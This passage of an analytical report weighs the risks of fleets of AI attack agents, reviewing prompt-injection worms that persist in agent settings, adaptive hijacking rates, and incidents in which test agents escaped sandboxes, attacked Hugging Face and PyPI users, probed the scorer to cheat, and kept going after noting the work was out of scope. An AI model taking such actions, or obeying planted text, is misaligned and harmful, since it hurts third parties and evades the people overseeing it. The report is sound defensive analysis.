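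None of the 140 attempts succeeded once new safeguards ran the tool in an isolated container, filtered what it read and blocked suspicious commands. This is encouraging, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested the safeguards against attacks they already knew about, and a real attacker would keep changing the text. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research in which adaptive attackers raised their success rate against twelve defences from nearly zero to over 90%.

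Developers can also warn an agent about traps. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an attack agent called Rouxii identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and in 19% when they didn't. Such a warning would help against something like Mantis, but less on a company's own network, where the hostile reply may come from a real server that an intruder has taken over.

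### Infections that pass between agents

A hijacked agent can also infect other agents. The idea goes back to Morris II, an experimental worm that made AI email assistants copy its text into new messages. *AgentWorm* tested a much more capable version on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running general-purpose AI agents. The worm's text gets an agent to copy it into the settings file the agent reads at startup. The agent then carries out the attacker's task each time it starts and passes the text to other agents in its chats.

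The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the worm got into the settings, carried out its task after a restart and then spread in an ordinary conversation. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. It succeeded 82% of the time when it arrived in an add-on, 55% through a direct message and 51% through a web page. Allowing it up to three tries made a large difference for some models. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, its success rate rose from 54% on the first try to 78%.

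Once the text was in the settings, it survived five restarts in all 90 tests. In separate tests, the infection passed through up to five agents in a row. Chains were longest when each agent passed on an add-on (4.8 steps on average) and shortest when each had to rewrite the message (3.0), because the wording became weaker and vaguer each time.

Some agents carried the infection without acting on it. The researchers saw this most clearly when they used OpenClaw's own controls to restrict which commands agents could run. They also tried running all the agent's tools in a sandbox, a temporary container that discards any changes when the session ends.

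| What the worm achieved | No added controls | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got into the settings | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Carried out its task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Spread to others | 76% | 70% | 0% |

The worm spread almost as well after harmful commands were restricted, though a check for those commands alone would have suggested it had been stopped. An infected agent that can do no harm itself may still pass the worm to one that can. The sandbox stopped the worm in all 180 trials because no change to the settings file outlasted the session. Yet none of the 82 public OpenClaw settings files that the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on. Written warnings in the agents' instructions worked less well than the sandbox, and even the most specific ones reduced the worm's overall success rate only from 65% to 37%.

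A security fleet could not simply copy this arrangement, because an agent that repairs a laptop has to make lasting changes. The agent would need to keep its own settings out of reach but still be able to change the rest of the device.

The worm in Zha and Wang's *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) spread between agents running on different software without any changes for each kind. It passed through three agents in a row, and nobody had to do anything after the first message. *AgentWorm* also worked on a second program, Hermes Agent, but it had to be adapted first, and its success rate there was 57%, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw. The ability of worms to work on different software is another reason why buying agents from two vendors may protect a company less than it expects.

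Zha and Wang give much weaker evidence about how often such a worm succeeds. They report 100% success on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models, but don't say how many trials this covers. They also withhold the names of the three programs they attacked while the developers work on fixes.

Their tests of permissions help explain the silent carriers. An agent that could not send messages stayed infected without infecting others. One that could not write files still spread the infection, but its own infection did not last. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions got a more powerful agent to run commands for it. In a security fleet, a harmless-looking agent that summarises alerts might influence an attack agent in the same way.

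Zha and Wang propose a defence against the worm, which needs an agent to save hostile text, reread it later and then do something risky. Their system stops an agent from rereading such text while the agent can still take risky actions, and blocks risky actions after the agent has read anything untrusted. They prove that this stops the worm, provided that the system detects every time an agent reads untrusted text and tracks everything derived from it. The rule would suit an assistant that mostly answers questions, but a strict version would leave an attack agent unable to work, because such an agent does almost nothing except read untrusted replies and then take risky actions.

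These experiments tested worms on general-purpose assistants in laboratories, not on security fleets. *AgentWorm* ran all its agents on one physical machine and included no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It shows that agents with writable settings and shared chats can sustain a worm, but its 63% figure is not an estimate for a security product with a different model.

### Orders from other software on the device

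An attacker who already has a program on the device may be able to give the agent orders directly, without hiding them in text it reads. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a developer installed one, it looked for AI coding assistants on the machine and told them to search for passwords, keys and other secrets. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help much against this, because the request arrives through the same channel as the owner's requests and the assistant has no obvious way to tell them apart.

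The malware in the Nx case used the assistants as search tools, much as the attack on Amazon Q tried to use an assistant's ability to delete files. An attack agent would be more useful to malware, since it may have permission to read files that the developer's account cannot. If any program on the laptop can give the agent a task, ordinary malware can use the agent's abilities as soon as it arrives. A company can prevent this by making the agent accept only tasks that come from the console and carry a signature that other programs on the laptop can't produce.

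In May 2026, the worm Mini Shai-Hulud installed itself in the settings of AI agents, as *AgentWorm* had done in the laboratory. Staff who delete the original malware but keep an agent's old settings may leave the infection in place. Matsuoka similarly points out that replacing an agent's model does not remove a malicious add-on, and that a cleaned agent can catch the infection again from another one. A company recovering a fleet would therefore have to restore the agents' settings, memory and add-ons as well as their programs.

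### How well current models resist

The best counterargument is that newer models are harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which people attacked 13 models. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from that contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a similar gap between models for instructions planted in technical documents. The planted instructions succeeded 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 56% on GPT-4o and between 84% and 90% on three small open models.

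A security agent on a laptop can use a small model that runs on the device itself, but the three small models tested were by far the easiest to hijack. They were old, so current small models may do better. A company that wants the most resistant model will probably have to use one that runs on a vendor's servers.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the best models could resist a more persistent attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent performed a task for its user and received a reply containing planted text. The attack succeeded if the agent then used an unrelated tool exactly as the attacker wanted. Sixteen AI agents worked on each attack, sharing notes and revising the text after each failure. Each could make up to 20 attempts, for a total of up to 320.

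| Model under attack | Scenarios it resisted after 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon, released in the autumn of 2026, is much harder to hijack than the other models. The attacking agents in this table also used Gemini 4 Argon. When they used an older Gemini model instead, none hijacked Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. Better models therefore help both attackers and defenders, and a fleet still running last year's model will face attackers using newer ones.

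The researchers switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, so a finished product should resist hijacking better. They also chose harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement, and a model might refuse an order it recognised as dangerous. Such refusals would protect an attack agent less, because its ordinary work includes breaking into machines and collecting passwords, and a malicious order may look like part of the job.

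The success rate also depends on the form of the attack. Kimi K2.5 ran 12% of Shah's planted commands, but *AgentWorm* succeeded against it 22% of the time on the first try and 40% after retries. A vendor that advertises a low injection success rate should state the attacker's goal and number of attempts.

### When thousands of agents read the same text

A low rate for each attempt can still be too high for a fleet. In the tests on Gemini 4 Argon, 13% of scenarios failed within 150 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.1%. Now suppose an attacker emails the same file to everyone in a company, and the agents on 10,000 laptops each read it once. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one does is

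1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000,

or more than 99.99%. About ten agents would obey on average. To keep the chance of any hijack below 5%, the rate for each reading would have to be less than about one in 195,000.

But identical agents are unlikely to fail independently. At the opposite extreme from independence, a text hijacks either all of them or none. The table shows both extremes and one invented case in between. In every row, a text hijacks ten agents on average.

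| How 10,000 agents respond | Chance that a text hijacks any agent | Typical number hijacked if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | More than 99.99% | 10 |
| One text in 100 works on a tenth of the agents | 1% | 1,000 |
| One text in 1,000 works on every agent | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The worst row depends on what the attacker needs. If one hijacked agent can reach the console, independent failures are worse because the attacker will almost certainly hijack at least one. If the agents have little access beyond their own laptops, ten hijacked agents are manageable, but 10,000 are a disaster.

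The attacker can practise, so shared failure may not be safer even though most texts would do nothing. If he can buy the product, or steal a copy from one laptop, he can try hundreds of texts in private and send the company only one that works. The relevant figure is then the chance that his search finds a working text, rather than 0.1%. For Gemini 4 Argon without its filters, that chance was 34% in 320 attempts. A text that worked once may not work every time, but if he sends it to 10,000 laptops, it only has to work on some of them.

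A vendor can make it harder for an attacker to practice by keeping the model on its own servers, where the vendor can notice a customer who submits hundreds of similar texts. The vendor can also give each company's agents somewhat different instructions. Neither measure helps much if the attacker can watch how the deployed agents respond and adjust his text.

A central tester reads hostile text too. If each reading had a 0.1% chance of hijacking the tester, an attacker who controls one server and gets one attempt every night would have a 31% chance of succeeding within a year. But staff have only one agent to watch, and an email to all employees doesn't automatically reach it.

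### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies tested an attack on a realistic security fleet. The comparison proposed earlier, between copies of a company network with and without a fleet, could do so if some runs began with planted text. The agents would need a current model, the vendor's usual filters and their normal permissions. The attackers would first practise on their own copy of the agent, then plant text in logs, files and replies from captured servers.

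The researchers should record how many agents obey each text, because any row of the table above could produce the same average over all texts. They should also check the settings and messages of agents that appear healthy, because command logs alone would miss agents that carry the infection without acting on it. Finally, they should repeat the attack after the defenders have cleaned the fleet. If the infection returns from an agent's memory or from a laptop that was switched off, the company has not regained control, even if every agent passed its last inspection.

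## Whether agents given attack tasks stay within their limits

An agent can also leave its scope without reading planted text. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had a target program, a flaw to exploit and a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to retrieve as proof. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

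### How a test at OpenAI reached Hugging Face

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions it gives its products, or the second model that can review risky actions. The agents worked in isolated containers with no direct internet access, but they shared one service, an internal server from which they installed software packages.

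Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck began to explore the package server, found that they could leave each other messages there, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

OpenAI had some warning. Agents had been leaving messages on the server since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and staff found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents were online and leaving messages again.

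On 10 July an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and shared them. The next day agents used Hugging Face accounts to upload files that extracted secrets from the company's servers and then ran the agents' commands on them. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

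The damage was limited in some ways. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, but the change never reached production. Another agent could not read further secrets because the credentials it had taken lacked the necessary permissions.

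Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still didn't know whose agents were responsible when it published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasons. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

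OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had and did not need to break in even to cheat.

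### What Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents spread across six runs. In each incident, the prompt stated that the model, a version of Claude, had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

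| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, and took data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

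Claude Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to enter the company's database. Like the security products hit by the Witty worm, the scanner was exposed because its job was to handle hostile material.

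### Why a rate per run is not a rate per agent

Anthropic's first search found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but it missed a fourth, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents as serious as those four. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million records. This rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, although the models had not changed.

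The two rates differ because they depend heavily on how many runs gave a model the opportunity to do harm. A better estimate for a fleet would be

crossings per year = runs per year × share with an opportunity × chance of taking it.

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If 10,000 agents each run once a night, they make 3.65 million runs a year. If only one run in 100,000 offered a similar opportunity, the agents would act outside their scope about 29 times a year with Mythos 5 and 11 times with either newer model.

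The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for a fleet. It could be much higher, because a resident agent works on a live network every night, whereas Claude reached a live network only by mistake.

### Mistaken belief, persistence and disregard

Anthropic first attributed its incidents mainly to Claude's mistaken belief that real companies were part of the exercise. Claude believed this because it had been told that it had no internet access. The research model's decision to stop seemed to support this explanation.

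In a later assessment, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to judge that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

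On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in which, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection also cannot explain this incident, but the model could still have mistaken real systems for part of the test.

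Over-persistence explains more of what happened at OpenAI. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Training had probably encouraged them to persist. In one exercise, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, but its tools offered no way to do so. It took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run.

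METR found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and then continued, which persistence alone doesn't explain. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 records, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

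These findings are somewhat uncertain. The records were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a less clear case of disregard than the agents at OpenAI, which knew they were exceeding their scope. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was in scope because the names matched and the company was reachable. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearly written scope might have stopped it.

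In a fleet, the mistaken belief that the network isn't real should be the easiest of the three problems to reduce, because the operator can truthfully tell every agent that it is. Persistence would be a routine problem, because an attack agent can't succeed on a laptop with no weaknesses, and such laptops will become more common the better the fleet works. A vendor can help by training agents to treat "found nothing" as a good result. Disregard of a known limit matters most, because a written scope doesn't protect against an agent that understands it and continues anyway.

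### Whether more agents make it worse

The message board let the agents at OpenAI learn how the scorer worked, which no single agent could do because its run ended when it submitted its answer. Agents near the end of their runs could leave behind small programs that sent the others information about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run such experiments, occasionally under pressure from other agents.

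Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. That rate can't be generalized to other groups of agents, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and the ones that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat. Agents can also exceed their limits without a group, as the models at Anthropic did when each acted alone.

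The group did sometimes restrain its members. One agent wanted to use email credentials from a hacked system to ask a researcher for access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent, then dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But this also shows that agents had begun to treat each other, rather than the people running the test, as the authority on what they could do.

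Putting some agents in charge of the rest would not necessarily keep a fleet within its limits. At OpenAI, coordinator agents assigned others to find ways of cheating. Forbidding agents to communicate may not be enough either, since OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart. Agents could exchange messages through any service they can all write to, such as a shared store of test results.

### How much the missing safeguards explain

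Defenders of attack agents can reply that these were tests with the safeguards deliberately lowered. OpenAI later measured how often a model in ExploitGym tried to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the rate of these attempts more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company checked. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

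This reply is strong for an office assistant but only partly convincing for an attack agent, because filters that block hacking would also block the agent's job. A vendor of attack agents would have to switch them off or loosen them. When Hugging Face staff investigating the break-in asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands, the filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use a downloadable model instead.

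The other safeguards are easier to keep. An attack agent can have careful instructions and a second model that reviews its actions, although the reviewer has to distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones and may accept the agent's excuses. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

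A hundredfold reduction would have left only seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, perhaps too few to organise anything. But OpenAI measured that reduction with its own products, and nobody has shown that it holds once a vendor has loosened the filters and instructed the model to attack. Despite the incident, OpenAI recommends that companies continuously run their own red-team agents to check that their defences still work.

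### Testing agents that may recognise a test

Newer models appear to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation, they took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it infers that someone is watching, or worse because it infers that nobody can get hurt. Either way, the result is a poor guide to what it would do on a company's laptops.

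A more convincing test would take place on real networks. With its customers' permission, a vendor could put a harmless decoy server just outside the agents' scope and leave its password on some laptops that have no other weaknesses. An agent that logged in would have crossed a known limit without harming anyone, and on an ordinary network it would see few signs of a test. The agents should have the permissions and safeguards of the finished product. Some should work alone and others share their findings, so that the vendor can see whether groups are worse at staying within their limits.

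Such a test would need many agents. If 10,000 of them ran for a month and none logged in, the rule of three used earlier for hijacked fleets would put the yearly chance of a crossing below about 0.36% per agent, assuming that agents fail independently. A fleet of that size could still have up to 36 crossings a year. The vendor would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, because a new model could behave differently on every laptop at once.

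## Which controls break the chain, and what they cost

Even if a vendor cannot show that its agents stay within their limits, it can add external controls that work regardless of what the agents do. Supporters of an attack fleet can argue that enough of these controls would remove the danger while keeping the benefit.

Official advice is more cautious. In joint guidance on agentic AI, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and three other agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to critical systems. An attack agent on every laptop would break both rules. In separate advice for defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that badly designed defensive AI can open new attack paths, for example by having too much access or relying on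 untrusted inputs.

### The smallest sets of controls that close every route

Matsuoka offers a way to check whether a set of controls is complete. His Order 66 scenario, in which a hidden rule turns many agents against their owner, needs six things to go wrong:

1. Someone plants a destructive rule.
2. The rule survives until the attacker needs it.
3. Something triggers it.
4. The agent has the authority to act.
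5. That authority covers something valuable.
6. Containment and recovery fail.

The attack must also reach many agents by one of the three routes described earlier: a shared release or later planting, each followed by a broadcast trigger, or spread from agent to agent. In logical form,

reach = (release and trigger) or (planting and trigger) or peers.

Matsuoka proves that eight minimal sets of controls close all three routes. Six of them contain a single control, because preventing any one of the six conditions is enough. The other two work on reach:

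- Block broadcast triggers and spread between agents.
- Block poisoned releases, later planting and spread between agents.

Leaving out any part of either set reopens an attack route. For example, a company that blocks poisoned releases and spread between agents is still exposed if someone plants a rule in a shared memory after release.

Scanning AI models before release is not enough. Matsuoka cites a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But even a perfect scanner would miss a rule planted later in an agent's memory, because the model would not have changed.

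Prompt filtering fails because a trigger can be a date or an ordinary combination of subjects, which a filter cannot reliably recognise as hostile. A perfect filter would stop the attack, since every route needs a trigger, but an imperfect one may stop some broadcasts and still let agents infect each other.

Matsuoka puts more trust in controls on the last three conditions, because software outside the model can enforce them without judging what a text means. Such controls can make agents less useful. He cites CaMeL, which prevents untrusted text from steering an agent's actions. With its security guarantee in place, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test, though some of the other tasks might have failed without it.

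An attack agent needs authority and targets to do its job, so recovery is the easiest of the three to protect, but it cannot undo data theft. Matsuoka's model assumes a hidden rule, whereas someone who steals the console can send an open command. Blocking hidden rules and triggers won't stop that person, so the company has to limit which commands the console can send and what the agents can reach.

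### Limits on a single agent

A company can keep the attack program off its laptops except during a test. The console sends the program to a laptop, which deletes it an hour later. If each of 10,000 laptops gets one such hour a month, about 14 of them have the program at any moment, so malware that lands on a laptop will rarely find it there to exploit. But an attacker who takes over the console can send the program to every laptop at once, and the program can still follow hostile instructions in text it reads during its hour. Monthly testing also leaves a new weakness untested for about 15 days on average, compared with 12 hours under nightly testing.

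The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls where one hands work to another. In a fleet, one agent could look for weaknesses and another could make repairs. The first would read hostile text but have no permission to change the laptop's software, while the second would never see the text. This works only if the first agent reports in a fixed form, such as a device name and a patch number, because a free-text report could carry hostile instructions to the second. The first agent could still do harm, because it may have to break into a machine to prove that a weakness is real. The company also gives up repairs that don't fit the form, such as a patch that an AI agent writes for a newly discovered flaw.

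Short-lived credentials make a captured agent less useful elsewhere. The agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job is finished. If each credential also works on only one laptop, a thief who copies it gains very little, though he could still attack the server that issues the credentials. These limits also don't apply to passwords the agent discovers, which may work for years. Under the one-laptop rule, the agent on the finance laptop in the earlier example could report the saved password but not try it on the server, so a central tester would have to prove that the weakness mattered.

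Written instructions are a weak way to enforce scope, because many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was out of scope and continued. A firewall can block traffic to any address outside the test, whether an agent is hijacked or misaligned, provided the agent cannot control the firewall. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every access request to limit how far a worm can spread.

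However, network barriers do not prevent damage inside the scope, and they can have flaws of their own. OpenAI's agents broke through a package server that was supposed to keep them off the internet. A laptop is also no longer behind the company's firewall once it leaves the office. The safest response is to switch off the attack functions whenever the laptop is elsewhere, but that removes one of the better reasons for using resident agents, their ability to test settings a central tester never sees.

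A ban on commands between agents blocks much of the spread from peer to peer, as long as it also covers shared files and message boards. It doesn't stop a broadcast from the console, or an agent that spreads by breaking into other machines. The ban also keeps agents from learning from each other, so thousands of them may repeat the same search. The console can restore some of that learning by passing on results in a fixed format.

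These controls can reinforce each other. Matsuoka breaks down the reproduction number as

*B* = λ × τ × *d* × *s* × *p*.

Here λ is the rate of contact with other agents and τ is how long the compromised agent stays active. The other three factors are the chances that the attack arrives (*d*), works (*s*) and lasts (*p*). Banning messages lowers λ, cancelling credentials quickly lowers τ, and settings that agents cannot change lower *p*. If *B* starts at 2, halving one factor reduces it only to 1, but halving all five reduces it to about 0.06. That assumes the controls don't share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that can switch them all off.

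### Limits on the control channel

Signed updates stop an attacker who controls only the delivery server, but not one who has the signing key or adds code before the vendor signs the update. Releasing updates in stages can limit the damage in those cases.

Suppose an update goes to 1% of a 10,000-device fleet, then to 10%, then to all of it, with a wait of *S* between stages. If staff notice a problem at time *D* after the first stage begins and halt the release at once, a poisoned update reaches

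- 100 devices if *D* is less than *S*,
- 1,000 devices if *D* is at least *S* but less than 2*S*,
- all 10,000 devices if *D* is 2*S* or more.

| Time until staff halt the release | One hour between stages | One day between stages | One week between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 minutes, as in the CrowdStrike outage | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 36 hours | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Nine months, as with SolarWinds | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

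Staging therefore protects well against an update that crashes machines but poorly against a backdoor that causes no visible problems. A small first stage can also miss a fault that affects only some devices. If a fault affects 1% of devices at random, a stage of 100 devices has a 37% chance of including none of them.

Longer waits also delay genuine fixes. The average device gets an update 1.89 × *S* after the first stage begins, which is almost two days with one-day waits and 13 days with one-week waits. The Witty worm struck the day after ISS released the fix. Even with one-day waits, about 90% of devices would still have lacked the fix at that point. A vendor could skip the stages for urgent fixes, but an attacker who controls the channel could then label a malicious update urgent. The devices or a separate service should therefore enforce the waits.

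The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) cited the CrowdStrike outage when it published advice on safe updates with CISA and the FBI. The agencies want software makers to put both code and configuration changes through defined phases. According to Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, these include a trial by the maker's own staff and a controlled first release to customers. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. In an attack fleet, the same rules should cover new models, prompts and target lists.

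A company can also give agents authority in stages. GovTechReview reports that the Australian agency advises giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. A company could start with agents that only collect information, then allow the agents on 1% of its laptops to carry out attacks.

Staged updates do not stop someone from sending an ordinary command, such as one to erase every laptop. After the attack on Stryker, CISA urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for wiping devices, running scripts and changing administrators' permissions. Health-ISAC's *Best Practices* (2026), written for the health sector, recommends a second approver for all destructive commands. The rule on administrators' permissions is essential because Stryker's intruder reportedly created a new administrator account and, without the rule, might have used it to approve their own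 request.

Microsoft (2026) says its version of the approval rule also covers commands that other programs send to Intune. It recommends limiting each administrator to certain devices, such as those in one region, and granting elevated privileges only for a limited time.

Two accounts are harder to steal than one, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of stealing one administrator's account. If thefts were independent, his chance of stealing both that account and a particular second one would be 0.01%. But the same phishing campaign may catch both people. If he gets the second account in a fifth of the cases where he gets the first, his chance of getting both is 0.2%, so the approval rule reduces the risk fivefold instead of a hundredfold. The rule also does nothing about a poisoned update from the vendor, unless the company has to approve updates too.

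Approval slows defenders down too. An administrator who wants to run an urgent repair script on every laptop at 3 a.m. may have to wake a colleague. Microsoft advises companies to plan an emergency route and review every use of it afterwards, but an intruder may also find that route. Approval is practical for fleet-wide commands but not for the everyday actions of individual agents. If each of 10,000 agents asked for one decision a night and each decision took a minute, the company would need 167 hours of staff time every night.

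Splitting laptops between two vendors limits how many one stolen signing key can compromise, but it adds a second key that could be stolen. Suppose each vendor protects half the laptops and has a 0.1% yearly chance of losing control of its key. The company is about twice as likely to lose control of some laptops as it would be with one such vendor, but each theft affects half as many. The expected loss is unchanged if losing half the laptops does half the damage. The chance of losing both halves in the same year falls to one in a million if the thefts are independent, which is valuable if the surviving half could keep the company running. Installing both vendors' agents on every laptop would be worse than using one vendor, since either key could compromise them all. With two vendors, staff also have to learn two products and may configure both less well.

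### Stopping a fleet and rebuilding it

A stop command sent through the fleet's console is useless if a thief controls the console. The company needs another way to stop the agents, such as network equipment that blocks their traffic or a separate service that cancels their credentials. Matsuoka recommends doing both at the start of an incident and making shared storage read-only, even if nobody yet knows where the hidden rule is. The vendor can also cut off any model that runs on its servers, although Guan and colleagues point out that this does not affect a worm that runs its own model.

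Stopping the agents does not restore machines that they have already crashed. Microsoft's *Windows security* describes Quick Machine Recovery, developed after the CrowdStrike outage, which lets administrators send repairs through Windows Update to computers that cannot start. This route does not depend on the security vendor, so it may still work when the vendor's own channel does not. However, it also adds another channel that an attacker could try to take over.

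If an outside stop mechanism removes all protection, an intruder could trigger it just before attacking, so it should switch off only the attack functions and leave the ordinary sensor running. It may also come too late, since a broadcast can finish in seconds.

Backups limit the harm when damage isn't stopped in time. Neither the agents nor the fleet's administrators should be able to change or delete them, and Matsuoka advises keeping at least one copy offline or managed by separate administrators. He also advises staff to rebuild an agent's memory from records of known origin instead of restoring it wholesale.

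Recovery from backups can be slow. If 50 technicians each need an hour per laptop, restoring 10,000 laptops takes 200 hours, or 25 working days. The company loses any work done since the last backup, and backups don't protect against someone who copies data instead of deleting it. Agents that are kept away from the backups also can't test them for weaknesses, so someone else has to.

### How small the added risk has to be

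Whether the controls are good enough depends on how much the fleet saves. In an illustrative example, a company has a 5% chance each year of a breach that costs $10 million, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. An attack fleet that cuts the chance of a breach by 30% saves $150,000. If a takeover of the whole fleet would cost $500 million, the added yearly chance of a takeover must stay below

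$150,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.03%,

or about once in 3,300 years. More generally,

break-even chance = yearly saving ÷ (full loss × share of the fleet reached).

The table applies this formula to different designs, assuming that the loss is proportional to the number of devices reached.

| Design | Yearly saving | Loss in a takeover | Break-even added chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on reach | $150,000 | $500 million | 0.03% |
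| At most 10% of devices reached | $150,000 | $50 million | 0.3% |
| At most 1% of devices reached | $150,000 | $5 million | 3% |
| At most 10% reached, but the controls halve the saving | $75,000 | $50 million | 0.15% |

Limiting the agents' reach can be worthwhile even when it makes them much less useful. In the last row, the controls halve the saving but reduce the loss tenfold, so the company can accept five times as much risk as it could without the controls.

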